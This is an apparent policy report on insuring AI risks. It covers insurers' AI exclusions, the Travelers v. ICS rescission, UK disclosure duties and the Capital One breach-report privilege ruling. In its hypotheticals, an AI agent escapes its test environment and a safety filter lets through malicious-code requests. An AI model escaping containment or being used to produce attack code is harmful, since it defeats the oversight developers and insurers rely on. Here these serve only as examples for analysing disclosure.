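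AI exclusions are spreading quickly. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard forms from Verisk, whose policy wording many US insurers use. One form excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from general liability cover if they arise from generative AI, while narrower forms exclude only some of these. Some insurers have written their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed wording, as quoted by CSIS, excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation alone could be enough to lose cover.

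CSIS cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. It counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026, which suggests that many of the 2,369 exclusions Bloomberg Law counted are filings by the same insurers in different states. A filing only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG says it has no current plans to use its own, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. The broker Marsh has told insurers that it will advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs imposes AI exclusions.

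### Which obstacles better data could remove

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria that are now the standard test of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association. The last column of the table is inferred from their reasons and is not part of their assessment.

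| Criterion | Concern about generative AI | Would shared data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random losses | Without systematic validation, insurers cannot tell whether failures are random | Partly |
| Maximum possible loss | One fault could disrupt many businesses | Little, since data reveal the size of the loss but don't reduce it |
| Average loss | Incidents can be very costly, and costs vary widely | Yes, with records of what incidents cost |
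| Loss frequency | Insurers have few past losses to count | Yes, with records of incidents and of total use |
| Information asymmetry | Insurers struggle to verify risks and safeguards | Yes, if they can check the data |
| Adequate premiums | Charges for uncertainty may be too high for small firms | Partly |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers hesitate to offer large policies | Partly |
| Public policy | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful content | No |
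| Legal permissibility | Copyright, liability and AI laws are changing | No |

Jia and colleagues single out maximum loss, average loss and information asymmetry as problems. In one passage, CSIS names loss frequency instead of average loss, but Jia and colleagues expect losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term. The Geneva Association, which acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, finds older, narrower AI systems easier to insure. This is consistent with Munich Re's choice of a mortgage-screening tool.

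### Whether insurance rewards safety

Insurers have made other technologies safer. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the body that writes many US fire codes, and that car insurers fund the crash tests that have shaped vehicle design for decades. An AI insurer could charge less for a well-tested system, or refuse to cover one without basic safeguards. Refusal puts strong pressure on a developer whose customers require their suppliers to carry insurance.

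A discount on a small policy gives a large developer little incentive to make repairs. Suppose a repair halves the yearly chance of a $1 billion incident from 1% to 0.5%. The repair cuts the expected loss by $5 million, but an insurer with a $50 million limit saves only $250,000 in expected claims. If the repair costs $1 million, it is worth making, but the insurer could not afford a discount large enough to pay for it.

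Critics can also object that an insurer testing its own customers is not independent, because it wants to sell policies and a strict test may send an applicant to a competitor. The usual reply is that an insurer loses money if it approves a dangerous system, whereas an auditor collects its fee either way. This does give the insurer a reason to test carefully, but only for losses that the policy covers, up to its limit. An insurer that excludes catastrophes has no financial reason to test for them. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, which would let insurers rely on tests they did not run.

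Insurance can also discourage people from recording problems. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes use a safety issue reported internally to deny cover to a company's directors and officers. He presented this as a way to help enforce a voluntary industry agreement. But managers may avoid putting a warning in writing if they expect it to jeopardise the directors' insurance.

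No public evidence appears to show that systems with better test scores cause smaller insured losses. A 2025 survey by the Lloyd's Market Association, quoted by CSIS, found that respondents mostly relied on "views and opinions rather than data", and that insurers collected little information on customers' use of AI. Test scores relate directly to losses under a policy that pays when a tool's error rate exceeds a threshold, because the test measures that error rate. They relate much less closely to losses from lawsuits. CSIS cites losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an airline chatbot's mistake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. It attributes them all to systems that generate false content, but the settlement concerned training data, so a test for false answers could not have predicted it.

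Jia and colleagues recommend that insurers start with small policies and learn from the claims. Cyber insurers started in a similar way. CSIS says their market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. Insurers would also learn mostly about small losses from small policies.

### Losses that strike many customers at once

A failure that affects many customers at once would not be easy to insure, even if the insurer knew everything about each customer. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted by CSIS, says insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

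Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. Expected claims are $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the customers use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Tests of individual customers would give the same 1% in both cases. If investors want a 5% return on the $1 billion the insurer must keep available, that capital costs $50 million a year, five times the expected claims.

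Insurers can respond by limiting how much they cover on any one model. The Royal Gazette quotes the view that insurers are developing ways to monitor their total exposure to dominant AI platforms. If the 1,000 customers were spread evenly over ten models that failed independently, expected claims would still be $10 million, but $200 million would be enough to pay all claims in all but about one year in 9,000. To apply such limits, insurers need customers to disclose which models they use, including those inside products they buy from others. Spreading the risk this way also requires ten models with unrelated faults, but CSIS notes that large businesses have only a handful of leading providers to choose from.

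CSIS proposes that the US government cover the top layer of losses that private insurers cannot spread, as governments already do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. Insurers would still need to price the layers below, but each sees only its own customers' claims. A developer can notice the same fault in thousands of customers' systems, often before any customer files a claim.

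## Wrong answers on an insurance form: the Travelers case

An insurer that cannot test a system itself relies on what the applicant says about it, and an applicant that gives a wrong answer can lose its cover. In July 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a cyber insurance policy because the customer, an electronics maker called International Control Services (ICS), had allegedly misdescribed its security. ICS was not an AI company, but Travelers had asked it about safeguards, as AI insurers now ask developers.

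### What ICS said and what Travelers found

The disputed answers concerned multi-factor authentication (MFA), which makes users prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a code sent to their phone. *Cyber Insurance, Rescission, and Damages Exposure* (Dedman, 2023) quotes the forms from the court filings. On 10 March 2022, ICS's president signed a statement that the company required MFA for web-based email, all remote access, and administrators' access to its servers and network equipment. On the form, Travelers told applicants that these were "the minimum controls that must be in place" to qualify for a policy, and that whoever ran IT security should help complete the form.

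In a longer application submitted on 31 March, ICS answered "Yes" about MFA for administrators but "N/A" about MFA for remote access. The two forms might have been consistent if nobody had remote access, but an underwriter who compared them had a reason to ask ICS about the difference.

ICS also disclosed that it had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020. The attackers had used an administrator's username and password, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). ICS said it had since improved its security. Travelers sold ICS a policy starting on 4 April, with a $1 million limit and a $22,193 premium.

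On 25 May, another ransomware attack reached an ICS server. After investigating, Travelers alleged that ICS had used MFA only on its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet. JD Supra (2022) reports that Travelers refunded the premium before suing. In the complaint, quoted in Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2022), Travelers asked the court to rescind the policy and declare that it had no duty to pay for, or defend ICS against, "any losses, costs or claims". Rescission cancels the whole policy from its start, rather than refusing a single claim.

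Within two months, ICS agreed to give up the policy. On 26 August, the two companies jointly asked the court to declare it void from its inception, and the court did so four days later. They agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, which prevents either side from bringing the same case again, and each paid its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS got its $22,193 back but lost up to $1 million of cover. The order ended cover for "any person or entity" under the policy, so ICS's managers also lost any personal protection it gave them.

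Because the parties settled, no judge decided whether ICS's answers were false or important enough to justify rescission. Bortnick and Meer note in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers* that the result is limited to its facts. But Travelers knew about the 2020 attack when it agreed to insure ICS, and it cancelled the policy over the assurances about MFA, so admitting a past incident did ICS less harm than overstating a safeguard.

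### The duty of fair presentation in the UK

A company cannot always avoid this danger by saying less. Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, a business must make a "fair presentation of the risk" before it buys insurance, even if the insurer asks nothing. It must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it needs to ask more questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms. Unless the insurer asks, the company may leave out facts that reduce the risk or that the insurer already knows.

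The company's material statements of fact must be substantially correct, while its statements of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith. What it discloses must also be reasonably clear. The government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* say this requirement is aimed partly at "data dumps". An AI developer that gave an underwriter 50,000 test transcripts without a summary would probably fail to meet it.

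The Act treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. The company also ought to know anything a reasonable search would have revealed, and that search can include asking staff. An incident in a developer's own log would usually be easy to find. But according to the notes, a search may not be expected to get an employee to admit their own negligence, so a mistake that an engineer never reported might fall outside the duty.

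An insurer has a remedy only if it proves that it would have acted differently had the presentation been fair. *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, a schedule to the Act, then grades the remedies:

| What the insurer proves | What it may do |
|---|---|
| The breach was deliberate or reckless | Cancel the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium |
| The breach was neither, but the insurer would have refused cover | Cancel the policy and refuse all claims, but return the premium |
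| The breach was neither, but the insurer would have set different terms | Apply those terms to the policy |
| The breach was neither, but the insurer would have charged more | Reduce the claim in proportion |

For the proportionate reduction, the insurer pays this share of the claim:

share paid = premium charged ÷ premium it would have charged

Under the UK Act, if Travelers had charged $22,193 but would have charged twice as much had ICS answered correctly, it would have owed half of ICS's claim. But Travelers said it would not have issued the policy at all. If it proved that, it could cancel the policy even if ICS had made an honest mistake, provided it returned the premium. The graded remedies therefore help a customer least when the insurer will not issue a policy without a particular safeguard.

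The Act also limits warranties. UK insurers used to declare an applicant's answers the "basis of the contract", which turned them into warranties and let the insurer escape liability over even a trivial error. Section 9 of the *Insurance Act 2015* prevents this. A policy can still contain other warranties, but under the reform described in *Insurance contract law*, breaking one suspends the insurer's liability instead of ending it, so cover resumes once the customer fixes the problem.

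### Misrepresentation and rescission in the US

US states differ on details such as whether an honest mistake is enough for rescission. According to JD Supra, an insurer may generally rescind a policy over a material misstatement or concealment even if the customer did not mean to deceive, but it has to prove its case. The broker Lockton adds, in *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, that the fact must be material to the risk but not necessarily to the claim. A developer that misstated how it tests for cyber misuse could therefore lose cover for an unrelated privacy lawsuit under the same policy.

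Leaving a question blank is not necessarily safe. In *Call One v. Berkley*, an Illinois case from 2023, a company said in 2011 that it knew of no circumstances likely to lead to a claim, then left a related question unanswered in 2018. The insurer later alleged that the company had known of a possible claim. *Insurer Can Rely on Prior Insurance Applications in Support of Rescission Claim* reports that the court found the insurer had adequately stated a case for rescission based on the old answer. The court did not decide whether the insurer should win that case.

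Proving materiality can be difficult. A Travelers company failed to establish it at an earlier stage of a suit against a building contractor, and in July 2026 a New York federal judge left the question for trial (Mealey's, 2026). In the ICS case, Travelers could point to a form that listed MFA as a minimum requirement. An AI insurer that collects evaluation scores without a rule for using them would find it harder to show that a different score would have changed its decision. It can solve this by stating its required score on the form, which would also show developers which answers matter most.

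### When an internal test contradicts the answer

Suppose a developer tests its safety filter on 1 March and finds that it blocks 92% of requests for malicious code. On 10 March, its insurance manager fills in a form that asks for this figure and answers "at least 99%". The developer buys the policy on 1 April for a premium of $500,000. In June, criminals use code from the developer's model to attack a business. The business sues the developer, which claims $8 million from its insurer. The insurer proves that it would have charged $800,000 if it had known about the test.

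Under the UK Act, the answer breaches the duty no matter who knew about the test, because it is a materially incorrect statement of fact. The remedy depends on what people knew. If only the testers had seen the result and the insurance manager made an honest mistake, the insurer would pay $500,000 ÷ $800,000, or 62.5%, of the claim, which is $5 million. If the chief executive had read the result and knowingly approved the wrong answer, the insurer could pay nothing and keep the premium.

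A case would be harder to decide if a senior manager had seen only the test and the insurance manager had seen only the form. The company would count as knowing the test result. But to refuse the whole claim, the insurer would have to prove that the company knew its presentation was unfair or did not care whether it was.

Under the Act, a person's knowledge includes anything they suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. A manager therefore could not safely tell testers to wait until the company has bought the policy before confirming a suspected fault. This weakens the incentive not to test, but only where someone already suspects a fault.

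The date of the test matters too. If the developer had run it on 20 March, the duty would have required it to correct the form before the contract began. If the developer ran the test in May, the duty would not apply again until renewal, although the policy itself might require an earlier report. But if the May test showed that the filter had never blocked more than 92%, the insurer would still have a remedy, because the original answer was wrong when the developer gave it. If attackers had instead found a new way past the filter in April, the original answer could have been correct.

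The developer could have written, "In our January test, the filter blocked 99% of requests." This would be true even if the filter performed worse in March, but it would not excuse leaving out the March result if management knew of it or would have found it with a reasonable search. A safer answer would give both results, with their dates and the versions of the system tested.

Under the general US rule, the insurer either rescinds the policy and pays nothing or fails to rescind it and owes the full $8 million, assuming the claim is otherwise valid. The rule does not provide for a reduced payment like the $5 million. In a state that accepts honest mistakes as grounds for rescission, the developer could lose the entire $8 million even if only its testers knew.

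### Safer wording and the insurer's objections

A US developer can try to negotiate protections that UK law partly provides. In a September 2026 interview with Help Net Security, David Halbreich, who represents policyholders, recommends that a misstatement count against the customer only if it was material and made knowingly or intentionally. The policy could remove cover only from the individuals responsible, or from the company only if certain named people knew. He also wants the policy to state that misstatements in the application are not grounds for rescinding the entire policy.

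Halbreich also suggests limiting a risk manager's attestation to their own knowledge, perhaps with a description of how staff report problems to them. He notes that a risk manager can more easily confirm that a policy exists than that everyone follows it. Several months before renewal, the manager should start asking what product teams are doing and which products the company may launch during the next policy period.

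These terms might have helped ICS. If its president honestly believed that MFA protected the servers, a knowledge requirement would have forced Travelers to prove otherwise. A materiality requirement would have helped less because Travelers had called MFA a minimum control.

Insurers have good reason to resist such terms. A server without MFA is equally exposed whether or not the president knows MFA is missing, and the insurer set its price for a protected server. Suppose MFA cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 4% to 1%. The expected loss is then $10,000 for a customer with MFA and $40,000 for one without it. If one customer in ten wrongly claims to have MFA and the insurer has to pay anyway, the average expected loss is $13,000, so accurate applicants pay about $3,000 extra to cover other people's mistakes.

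A knowledge requirement can also reward a signer who avoids asking questions, and the customer holds most of the evidence of what the signer knew. Bortnick and Meer argue that insurers should be able to demand proof of an applicant's statements, and report a growing consensus that technical and security chiefs should supply the technical answers. A reasonable compromise would combine Halbreich's knowledge limit with a duty to search, as the UK Act does. The insurer would pay for faults that nobody could reasonably have found, while the company would remain responsible for a test result in its own files.

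### Directors' insurance and internal warnings

Internal warnings can also affect directors-and-officers insurance, which protects executives from personal liability. In October 2026, Hindustan Times reported that David Sacks had suggested insurers could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety issue reported internally. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) covered a September interview in which he had said developers were responsible for safety and suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown.

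The threat of losing cover could work if it applied to executives who ignored a warning or hid it from the insurer. Suppose an engineer reports that an AI agent has escaped its test environment, and the directors then tell their insurer that they know of nothing likely to lead to a claim. The report would be strong evidence that their answer was false. Directors who expected to lose cover this way would have a reason to read such reports, fix the faults and disclose them.

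But if managers kept such warnings unwritten to protect the directors' cover, their silence would not necessarily be lawful, since the UK rules cover what managers know or deliberately avoid confirming. Their knowledge would be much harder to prove, though, and engineers might also be less likely to investigate the fault. The effect would be worse if one executive's concealment removed cover from all the others, because even an innocent director could then lose cover because of a colleague's paperwork.

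Sacks's suggestion is therefore more likely to deter reporting than encourage it, unless the policy protects people who report and act on a problem. Halbreich's limit on who loses cover would help, since a director who passed on a warning would stay covered even if another director hid it. The company would still have to worry that the report might reach an injured customer's lawyers.

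## Breach reports withheld from cyber insurers: the Capital One case

On 19 July 2019, Capital One, a large American bank, identified unauthorised access to its systems, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020). The intruder had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers, including social security and bank account numbers (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023). Capital One brought in lawyers at once to keep the investigation confidential, but a federal court ordered it to give the resulting report to customers who were suing it. Many lawyers now tell investigators not to write such reports, which leaves insurers with less evidence about why security fails.

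### How Capital One commissioned the report

Capital One had hired the cybersecurity firm Mandiant years before the breach. Under a 2015 contract and a work order from January 2019, Mandiant would respond to any incident, analyse the evidence, help with repairs and write a final report. The bank paid for this from a fund for what it called "business critical" expenses.

Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after it discovered the breach. On 24 July, the bank, Debevoise and Mandiant signed a new agreement. It covered the same kinds of work on the same payment terms as before, but Mandiant would now take direction from Debevoise and deliver its findings to the firm. Customers filed the first of several lawsuits on 30 July, according to Willkie (2020).

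Mandiant finished its report on 4 September. The report described how the breach unfolded, where the bank's defences had failed and what the bank should repair. It went first to Debevoise, then to the bank's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the outside auditor. Mandiant's fees came first from a retainer that Capital One had already paid under the January work order, then from the bank's cybersecurity budget. In December, the bank relabelled the payments from that budget as legal expenses.

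### Attorney-client privilege and work-product protection

Two forms of legal privilege matter after a breach. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It can extend to an outside expert whom a lawyer needs in order to advise the client, such as an accountant in a complicated tax case. Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because of a current or reasonably expected lawsuit. An opponent can sometimes overcome this protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no reasonable way to get an equivalent elsewhere.

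Neither protection covers the underlying facts. The customers suing Capital One could obtain event logs and network diagrams even if Mandiant's report was withheld. But the report would save them the work of reconstructing the breach, and it came from the bank's own expert.

A company can also waive protection by showing the material to an outsider. Waiver matters only if the document was protected in the first place, and Capital One lost on that question. The bank claimed only work-product protection, so the outcome depended on why Mandiant had written the report.

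### Why the court ordered Capital One to hand it over

A magistrate judge, who handles disputes before trial, ruled for the customers in May 2020. Capital One objected, and on 25 June a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld the order in *In re: Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. Both judges asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant prepared the report, and whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if no one had expected a lawsuit.

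Nobody disputed that lawsuits were likely, but Capital One also had to prove that the threat of litigation had changed the report, and it couldn't. The new agreement described the same work Mandiant already owed the bank. The magistrate judge found that the bank's only significant evidence was that Debevoise had directed the work and received the report first.

Capital One argued that a report written for business purposes would have focused on repairs, while Debevoise had steered Mandiant towards questions of legal liability. The district judge rejected this argument because Mandiant would have had to investigate the causes of the breach either way. The bank also cited a short internal report by its own cybersecurity team as a sign of what it would have produced without lawyers, but the judge found no evidence that Mandiant's report would have resembled the internal one.

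The wide distribution of the report also counted against the bank. Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel* quotes the magistrate judge's view that sharing the report did "not necessarily constitute a waiver", but he treated the distribution as evidence that the bank had needed the report for business and regulatory reasons. The district judge agreed and left the question of waiver undecided. Sharing a report can therefore weaken a company's claim to protection even if sharing a protected document with the same recipient would not have waived that protection.

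Capital One had to produce the report under a protective order, which restricts what the other side may do with confidential material, so the ruling did not make the report public. The bank's dealings with its regulators received more protection. Mealey's (2020) reported that in October 2020 a magistrate judge refused to make the bank's chief information officer give answers withheld under the bank examination privilege, which covers a regulator's confidential supervision of a bank.

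Capital One warned that the decision would encourage companies to stop keeping investigators on retainer, or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. The judge replied that companies could use separate firms, separate teams or a different scope of work. Other companies have protected their reports this way. Mandiant's report on a breach at the credit bureau Experian kept its protection, partly because Experian's incident team received only a redacted version. The retailer Target ran two investigations and protected the one its lawyers supervised.

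These rulings suggest how a US court might treat an AI developer's records. A developer that already pays an outside firm to test its models and investigate failures would be in much the same position as Capital One if a law firm rehired that outside firm after an incident. Routine evaluation data would probably have even less protection. Schwarcz and colleagues describe the case of Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that tried to withhold security audits from the two years before its breach. The court did not allow this, calling the audits normal business functions even though lawyers had supervised them. A developer that tests every model before release would struggle to argue that it does so because of a lawsuit. It therefore has little privilege to lose by sharing the results with an insurer, although each additional copy could still leak.

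### How lawyers responded

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. All 23 lawyers they interviewed said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that the share of his cases producing a written report had fallen from three quarters before the Capital One ruling to a quarter or less. An investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5% of cases.

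When investigators did write a report, the lawyers usually helped to draft it. They removed adjectives, opinions and statements that a particular server was vulnerable. Many also kept recommendations out of the report, because a company that received nine recommendations and adopted three could look negligent if a later attack exploited one of the other six. Some lawyers passed on the investigators' advice orally or in their own memos. Investigators complained that the lawyers made mistakes, and that a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block was too long to read out over the phone.

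Several lawyers were least likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. For example, suppose a written report would help staff cut the yearly chance of another $5 million breach from 6% to 3%, which saves $150,000 a year on average. If there is a 4% chance that customers will sue and obtain the report, and it would then add $2 million to the settlement, its expected legal cost is $80,000, so the report is worth writing. If the chance is 50%, the expected legal cost is $1 million, more than six years of savings. The company then has a financial reason to avoid a report on the kind of breach from which it could learn the most.

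This reasoning doesn't justify avoiding reports after most breaches. Schwarcz and colleagues cite research showing that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits get far enough that companies must hand over documents. Yet the law firms most committed to secrecy specialised in handling large numbers of fairly small incidents. The researchers suggest that these firms may exaggerate the danger because doing so keeps lawyers in charge of the response.

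Insurers helped to create this arrangement. Many cyber policies include instructions to call a hotline after an attack, and an investigator said many of these hotlines connect directly to a law firm. Insurers also keep lists of approved law firms, which depend on the insurers for business. These firms then withhold the investigators' findings from the insurers that sent them the work.

### What the interviews can show

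Interviews are a good way to learn how lawyers handle an investigation and explain their choices. This study also covered a large part of the market. The researchers interviewed lawyers at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators at 65% of the cybersecurity firms with similar ties. They sent participants a summary of the findings to check, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

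But the researchers acknowledge that interviews cannot show how common a practice is or what causes it. The estimates of 5% and three quarters each come from one person's memory. Several lawyers blamed the Capital One ruling for the decline in reports, but the researchers had no count of reports from before and after it. A rise in ransomware attacks may also have contributed, since these attacks often call for a faster investigation and less often involve stolen personal data.

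Both the investigators and the lawyers in the study said that written reports had become rarer. Their agreement is more persuasive than either group's account alone because their interests differ. Investigators sell reports and would like to write more of them, while lawyers are paid to protect confidentiality. The evidence that security suffered as a result is weaker and consists mostly of investigators' opinions. The study did not compare later attacks on companies that had received reports with attacks on companies that hadn't.

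### Sharing a protected report with an auditor or insurer

If a report does have protection, the effect of sharing it depends on which form of privilege applies and who receives it.

| Recipient | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Sharing can waive it | Usually survives, though courts disagree |
| Cyber insurer | May survive if the two share a legal interest, but courts have not settled this | Usually survives unless the insurer is an opponent in the dispute |
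| Regulator | Courts disagree | Courts disagree |

The leading case on auditors is *United States v. Deloitte*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC decided in 2010. Dow Chemical had shown its auditor, Deloitte, documents about a tax dispute that Dow expected to end in court. The government argued that Dow had waived work-product protection by doing so. The court disagreed because Deloitte, although an auditor may challenge a company's accounts, was not Dow's opponent in the dispute, and Dow could reasonably expect it to keep the documents confidential.

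Attorney-client privilege is more fragile because it depends on confidentiality between lawyer and client, so disclosure to any outsider can end it. The lawyers interviewed were more likely to refuse auditors than any other outsiders, and some cited auditors' requests as another reason not to commission a report. They would answer narrow factual questions instead. When one auditor asked whether attackers had reached the system holding the company's financial records, the lawyer said no without offering any evidence.

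Under the reasoning in *Deloitte*, a company could often show work product to its cyber insurer too. If customers sue over a breach, the insurer may have to pay, so it wants the company to win. The insurer might later dispute whether the policy covers the loss, but that would be a different lawsuit from the one the lawyers prepared the document for.

To keep attorney-client privilege over a report it shares with its insurer, the company would need the common-interest doctrine, which lets parties with a shared legal interest exchange privileged material. Courts generally apply it when a policyholder and its liability insurer are defending a claim together. In *Linde Thomson v. Resolution Trust Corporation* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was willing to protect a law firm's communications with its insurer if they sought legal advice about a concrete claim, but not if they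 had no real connection to legal advice. A breach investigation often begins before anybody has sued, so a company may find it hard to show that the doctrine applies. Schwarcz and colleagues found no case that directly decided the question for cyber insurers. They suggest that this is partly because insurers accept the lawyers' warnings, so the issue seldom reaches a judge.

An insurer can also use a shared interest against its own customer. In *Waste Management v. International Surplus Lines* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court let insurers see the defence files from lawsuits their customer had settled, even though the insurers were disputing whether they had to pay. Many courts elsewhere have declined to follow the decision, but it shows why a company's lawyer might worry about the insurer as well as the people suing.

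One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that he always complied with requests from the US securities regulator, because damaging that relationship would harm his client more than the risk to privilege. Many lawyers, however, thought it was not worth complying with requests from the FTC. One said the FTC often asked for anything the company had given another part of government, so information shared with one agency may reach others.

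### What insurers received

Insurers almost never received written findings. Lawyers usually briefed them by phone and answered only factual questions about the attack and the response. An insurance broker said lawyers sometimes showed slides but would not let insurers keep copies or take photographs. Explanations passed from investigator to company to lawyer to insurer, and often arrived wrong or too vague to improve underwriting.

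Lawyers said they were protecting privilege, but some also feared that an insurer would use the findings to refuse a claim or raise the premium. The Travelers case shows that this fear is reasonable, because an investigation that finds a server lacked multi-factor authentication can contradict what the company said on its insurance application.

Insurers had reasons to tolerate the secrecy. They often pay for lawsuits after a breach, so a damaging report could cost them money. An insurer that demanded more documents than its rivals might also lose customers. Many insurers did not know how to use a forensic report, and one said carriers were desperate for data but didn't know which data they needed. Underwriters wanted the reports more than claims staff did.

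A few insurers pushed harder for information. One foreign insurer refused to pay a claim until it saw the report, and the customer handed it over. Another had drafted a policy clause requiring customers to supply all reports by outside investigators. A third held a discussion with the customer after paying each claim, hoping that customers would speak freely once they had their money. This often failed, and the insurer sometimes refused to renew the policy as a result. Customers had good reason to stay guarded, since the insurer could use their answers to decide on next year's cover.

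Credit card companies get access to breach findings by contract. After a breach involving card data, a merchant must let a certified investigator examine the breach and share the findings with the card industry's standards council. Target accepted that its customers' lawyers could obtain the certified investigator's report and protected only the separate investigation done for its own lawyers. An AI insurer could similarly require any policyholder making a claim to provide a factual report of what the system did, which safeguards were running and what the failure cost. The policyholder's lawyers could keep their own analysis of liability confidential. This would work best if several insurers adopted the same requirement, because customers could otherwise choose an insurer that asked for less.

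### How cyber insurers set their prices

More reports would improve pricing only if insurers used them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry. The insurers' questionnaires asked about safeguards such as encryption and multi-factor authentication but often missed how companies had configured them. Insurers could have checked more thoroughly, but they and brokers did not want to annoy customers who could buy a policy elsewhere with less trouble.

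When premiums don't reflect how good a company's security is, the company has little reason to improve it. Suppose two companies with the same revenue each pay a $60,000 premium. One spends $15,000 a year on a safeguard that cuts its expected insured losses from $45,000 to $20,000. The insurer saves $25,000 a year on average, but the company still pays the same premium and is $15,000 worse off, unless the safeguard also prevents losses the policy doesn't cover. If the insurer could verify the safeguard and took $20,000 off the premium, each would gain $5,000.

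Insurers also failed to foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. They doubled or tripled premiums for many customers, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. A general price rise like this makes careful companies pay for other companies' losses, because the insurer knows its old prices were too low but not which customers caused the problem.

Security controls had some influence on price. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky and colleagues studied the pricing formulas that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many relied on flat rates or the insured company's size, but the more sophisticated ones also used applicants' answers about their security controls. After the ransomware surge, some controls became conditions of cover, such as the multi-factor authentication that Travelers required in 2022.

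This suggests that insurers came to care about controls, but it is weaker evidence that they knew which ones worked. One underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues that her company had overhauled its ransomware pricing in 2020 based on her own understanding rather than "real data". Schwarcz and Wolff add that even insurers' own claims files often do not record which safeguards were in place during an attack, partly because the lawyers didn't want it recorded. Secrecy and blunt pricing therefore reinforced each other, because insurers could not learn which controls reduced losses and companies had little prospect of a lower premium for sharing that information.

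Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have similar trouble, because many AI incidents are invisible to outsiders and experts disagree about the best safeguards. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are hard to conceal and may happen often enough to provide useful data.

### A privilege for safety analyses

A legislature could let companies share their analyses without having to disclose them to opponents in court, as US law does for hospitals. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can analyse an error and send the analysis to a registered patient safety organisation, which studies such reports to find ways of preventing harm. The analysis is then privileged in most court cases, even if the hospital did not route it through a lawyer. Medical records and other information that exists separately remain available to patients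 under the ordinary rules.

A similar law for AI could protect a developer's root-cause analysis once the developer had sent it to an approved safety body. It would not protect the original logs or tests run for the developer's own purposes. To help with underwriting, the law would also have to name insurers as permitted recipients and state that sharing the analysis with them does not waive the privilege. Congress passed narrower cybersecurity laws in 2015 and 2022 that let companies send certain information to the federal government without waiver, but Schwarcz and colleagues point out that these laws do little for insurers.

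The main objection is that a privilege could hide evidence from injured people. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose, and the developer's analysis finds that its engineers had known of the fault for three months. An injured patient could still demand the engineers' messages and the test results, but she might need an expensive expert to search 100,000 pages for what the analysis explains in ten. A company might also try to label ordinary records as safety analysis. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a Florida hospital claimed that the 2005 Act protected reports of adverse incidents that state law required it to keep. The Florida Supreme Court rejected the claim, but the family had to take the case to that court to get the reports.

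Defenders of a privilege can reply that injured people gain nothing from a report that nobody writes. This argument is strong when lawyers would have prevented the report without a privilege. It is much weaker in a case like Capital One's, where the bank had a contract for a report before the breach and needed one for its regulators, so a privilege would only have kept evidence from the customers.

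Schwarcz and colleagues reject earlier proposals for a broad cybersecurity privilege partly for this reason. Those proposals would also have covered security work done before a breach, although most of the people interviewed thought that fear of disclosure had little effect on such work. They would protect only the response to an incident, and in exchange would require companies to publish standard facts about it that regulators and injured people could use. This is better than a privilege alone, because the public would get the facts even if the analysis stayed private. Someone would still have to check that the published facts were complete.

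California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report on their systems' risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff welcome this requirement because the reports could build up the kind of data that cyber insurers lacked. They point out that companies could have begun reporting cyber incidents 20 years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers would collect the information.

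## The outside review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

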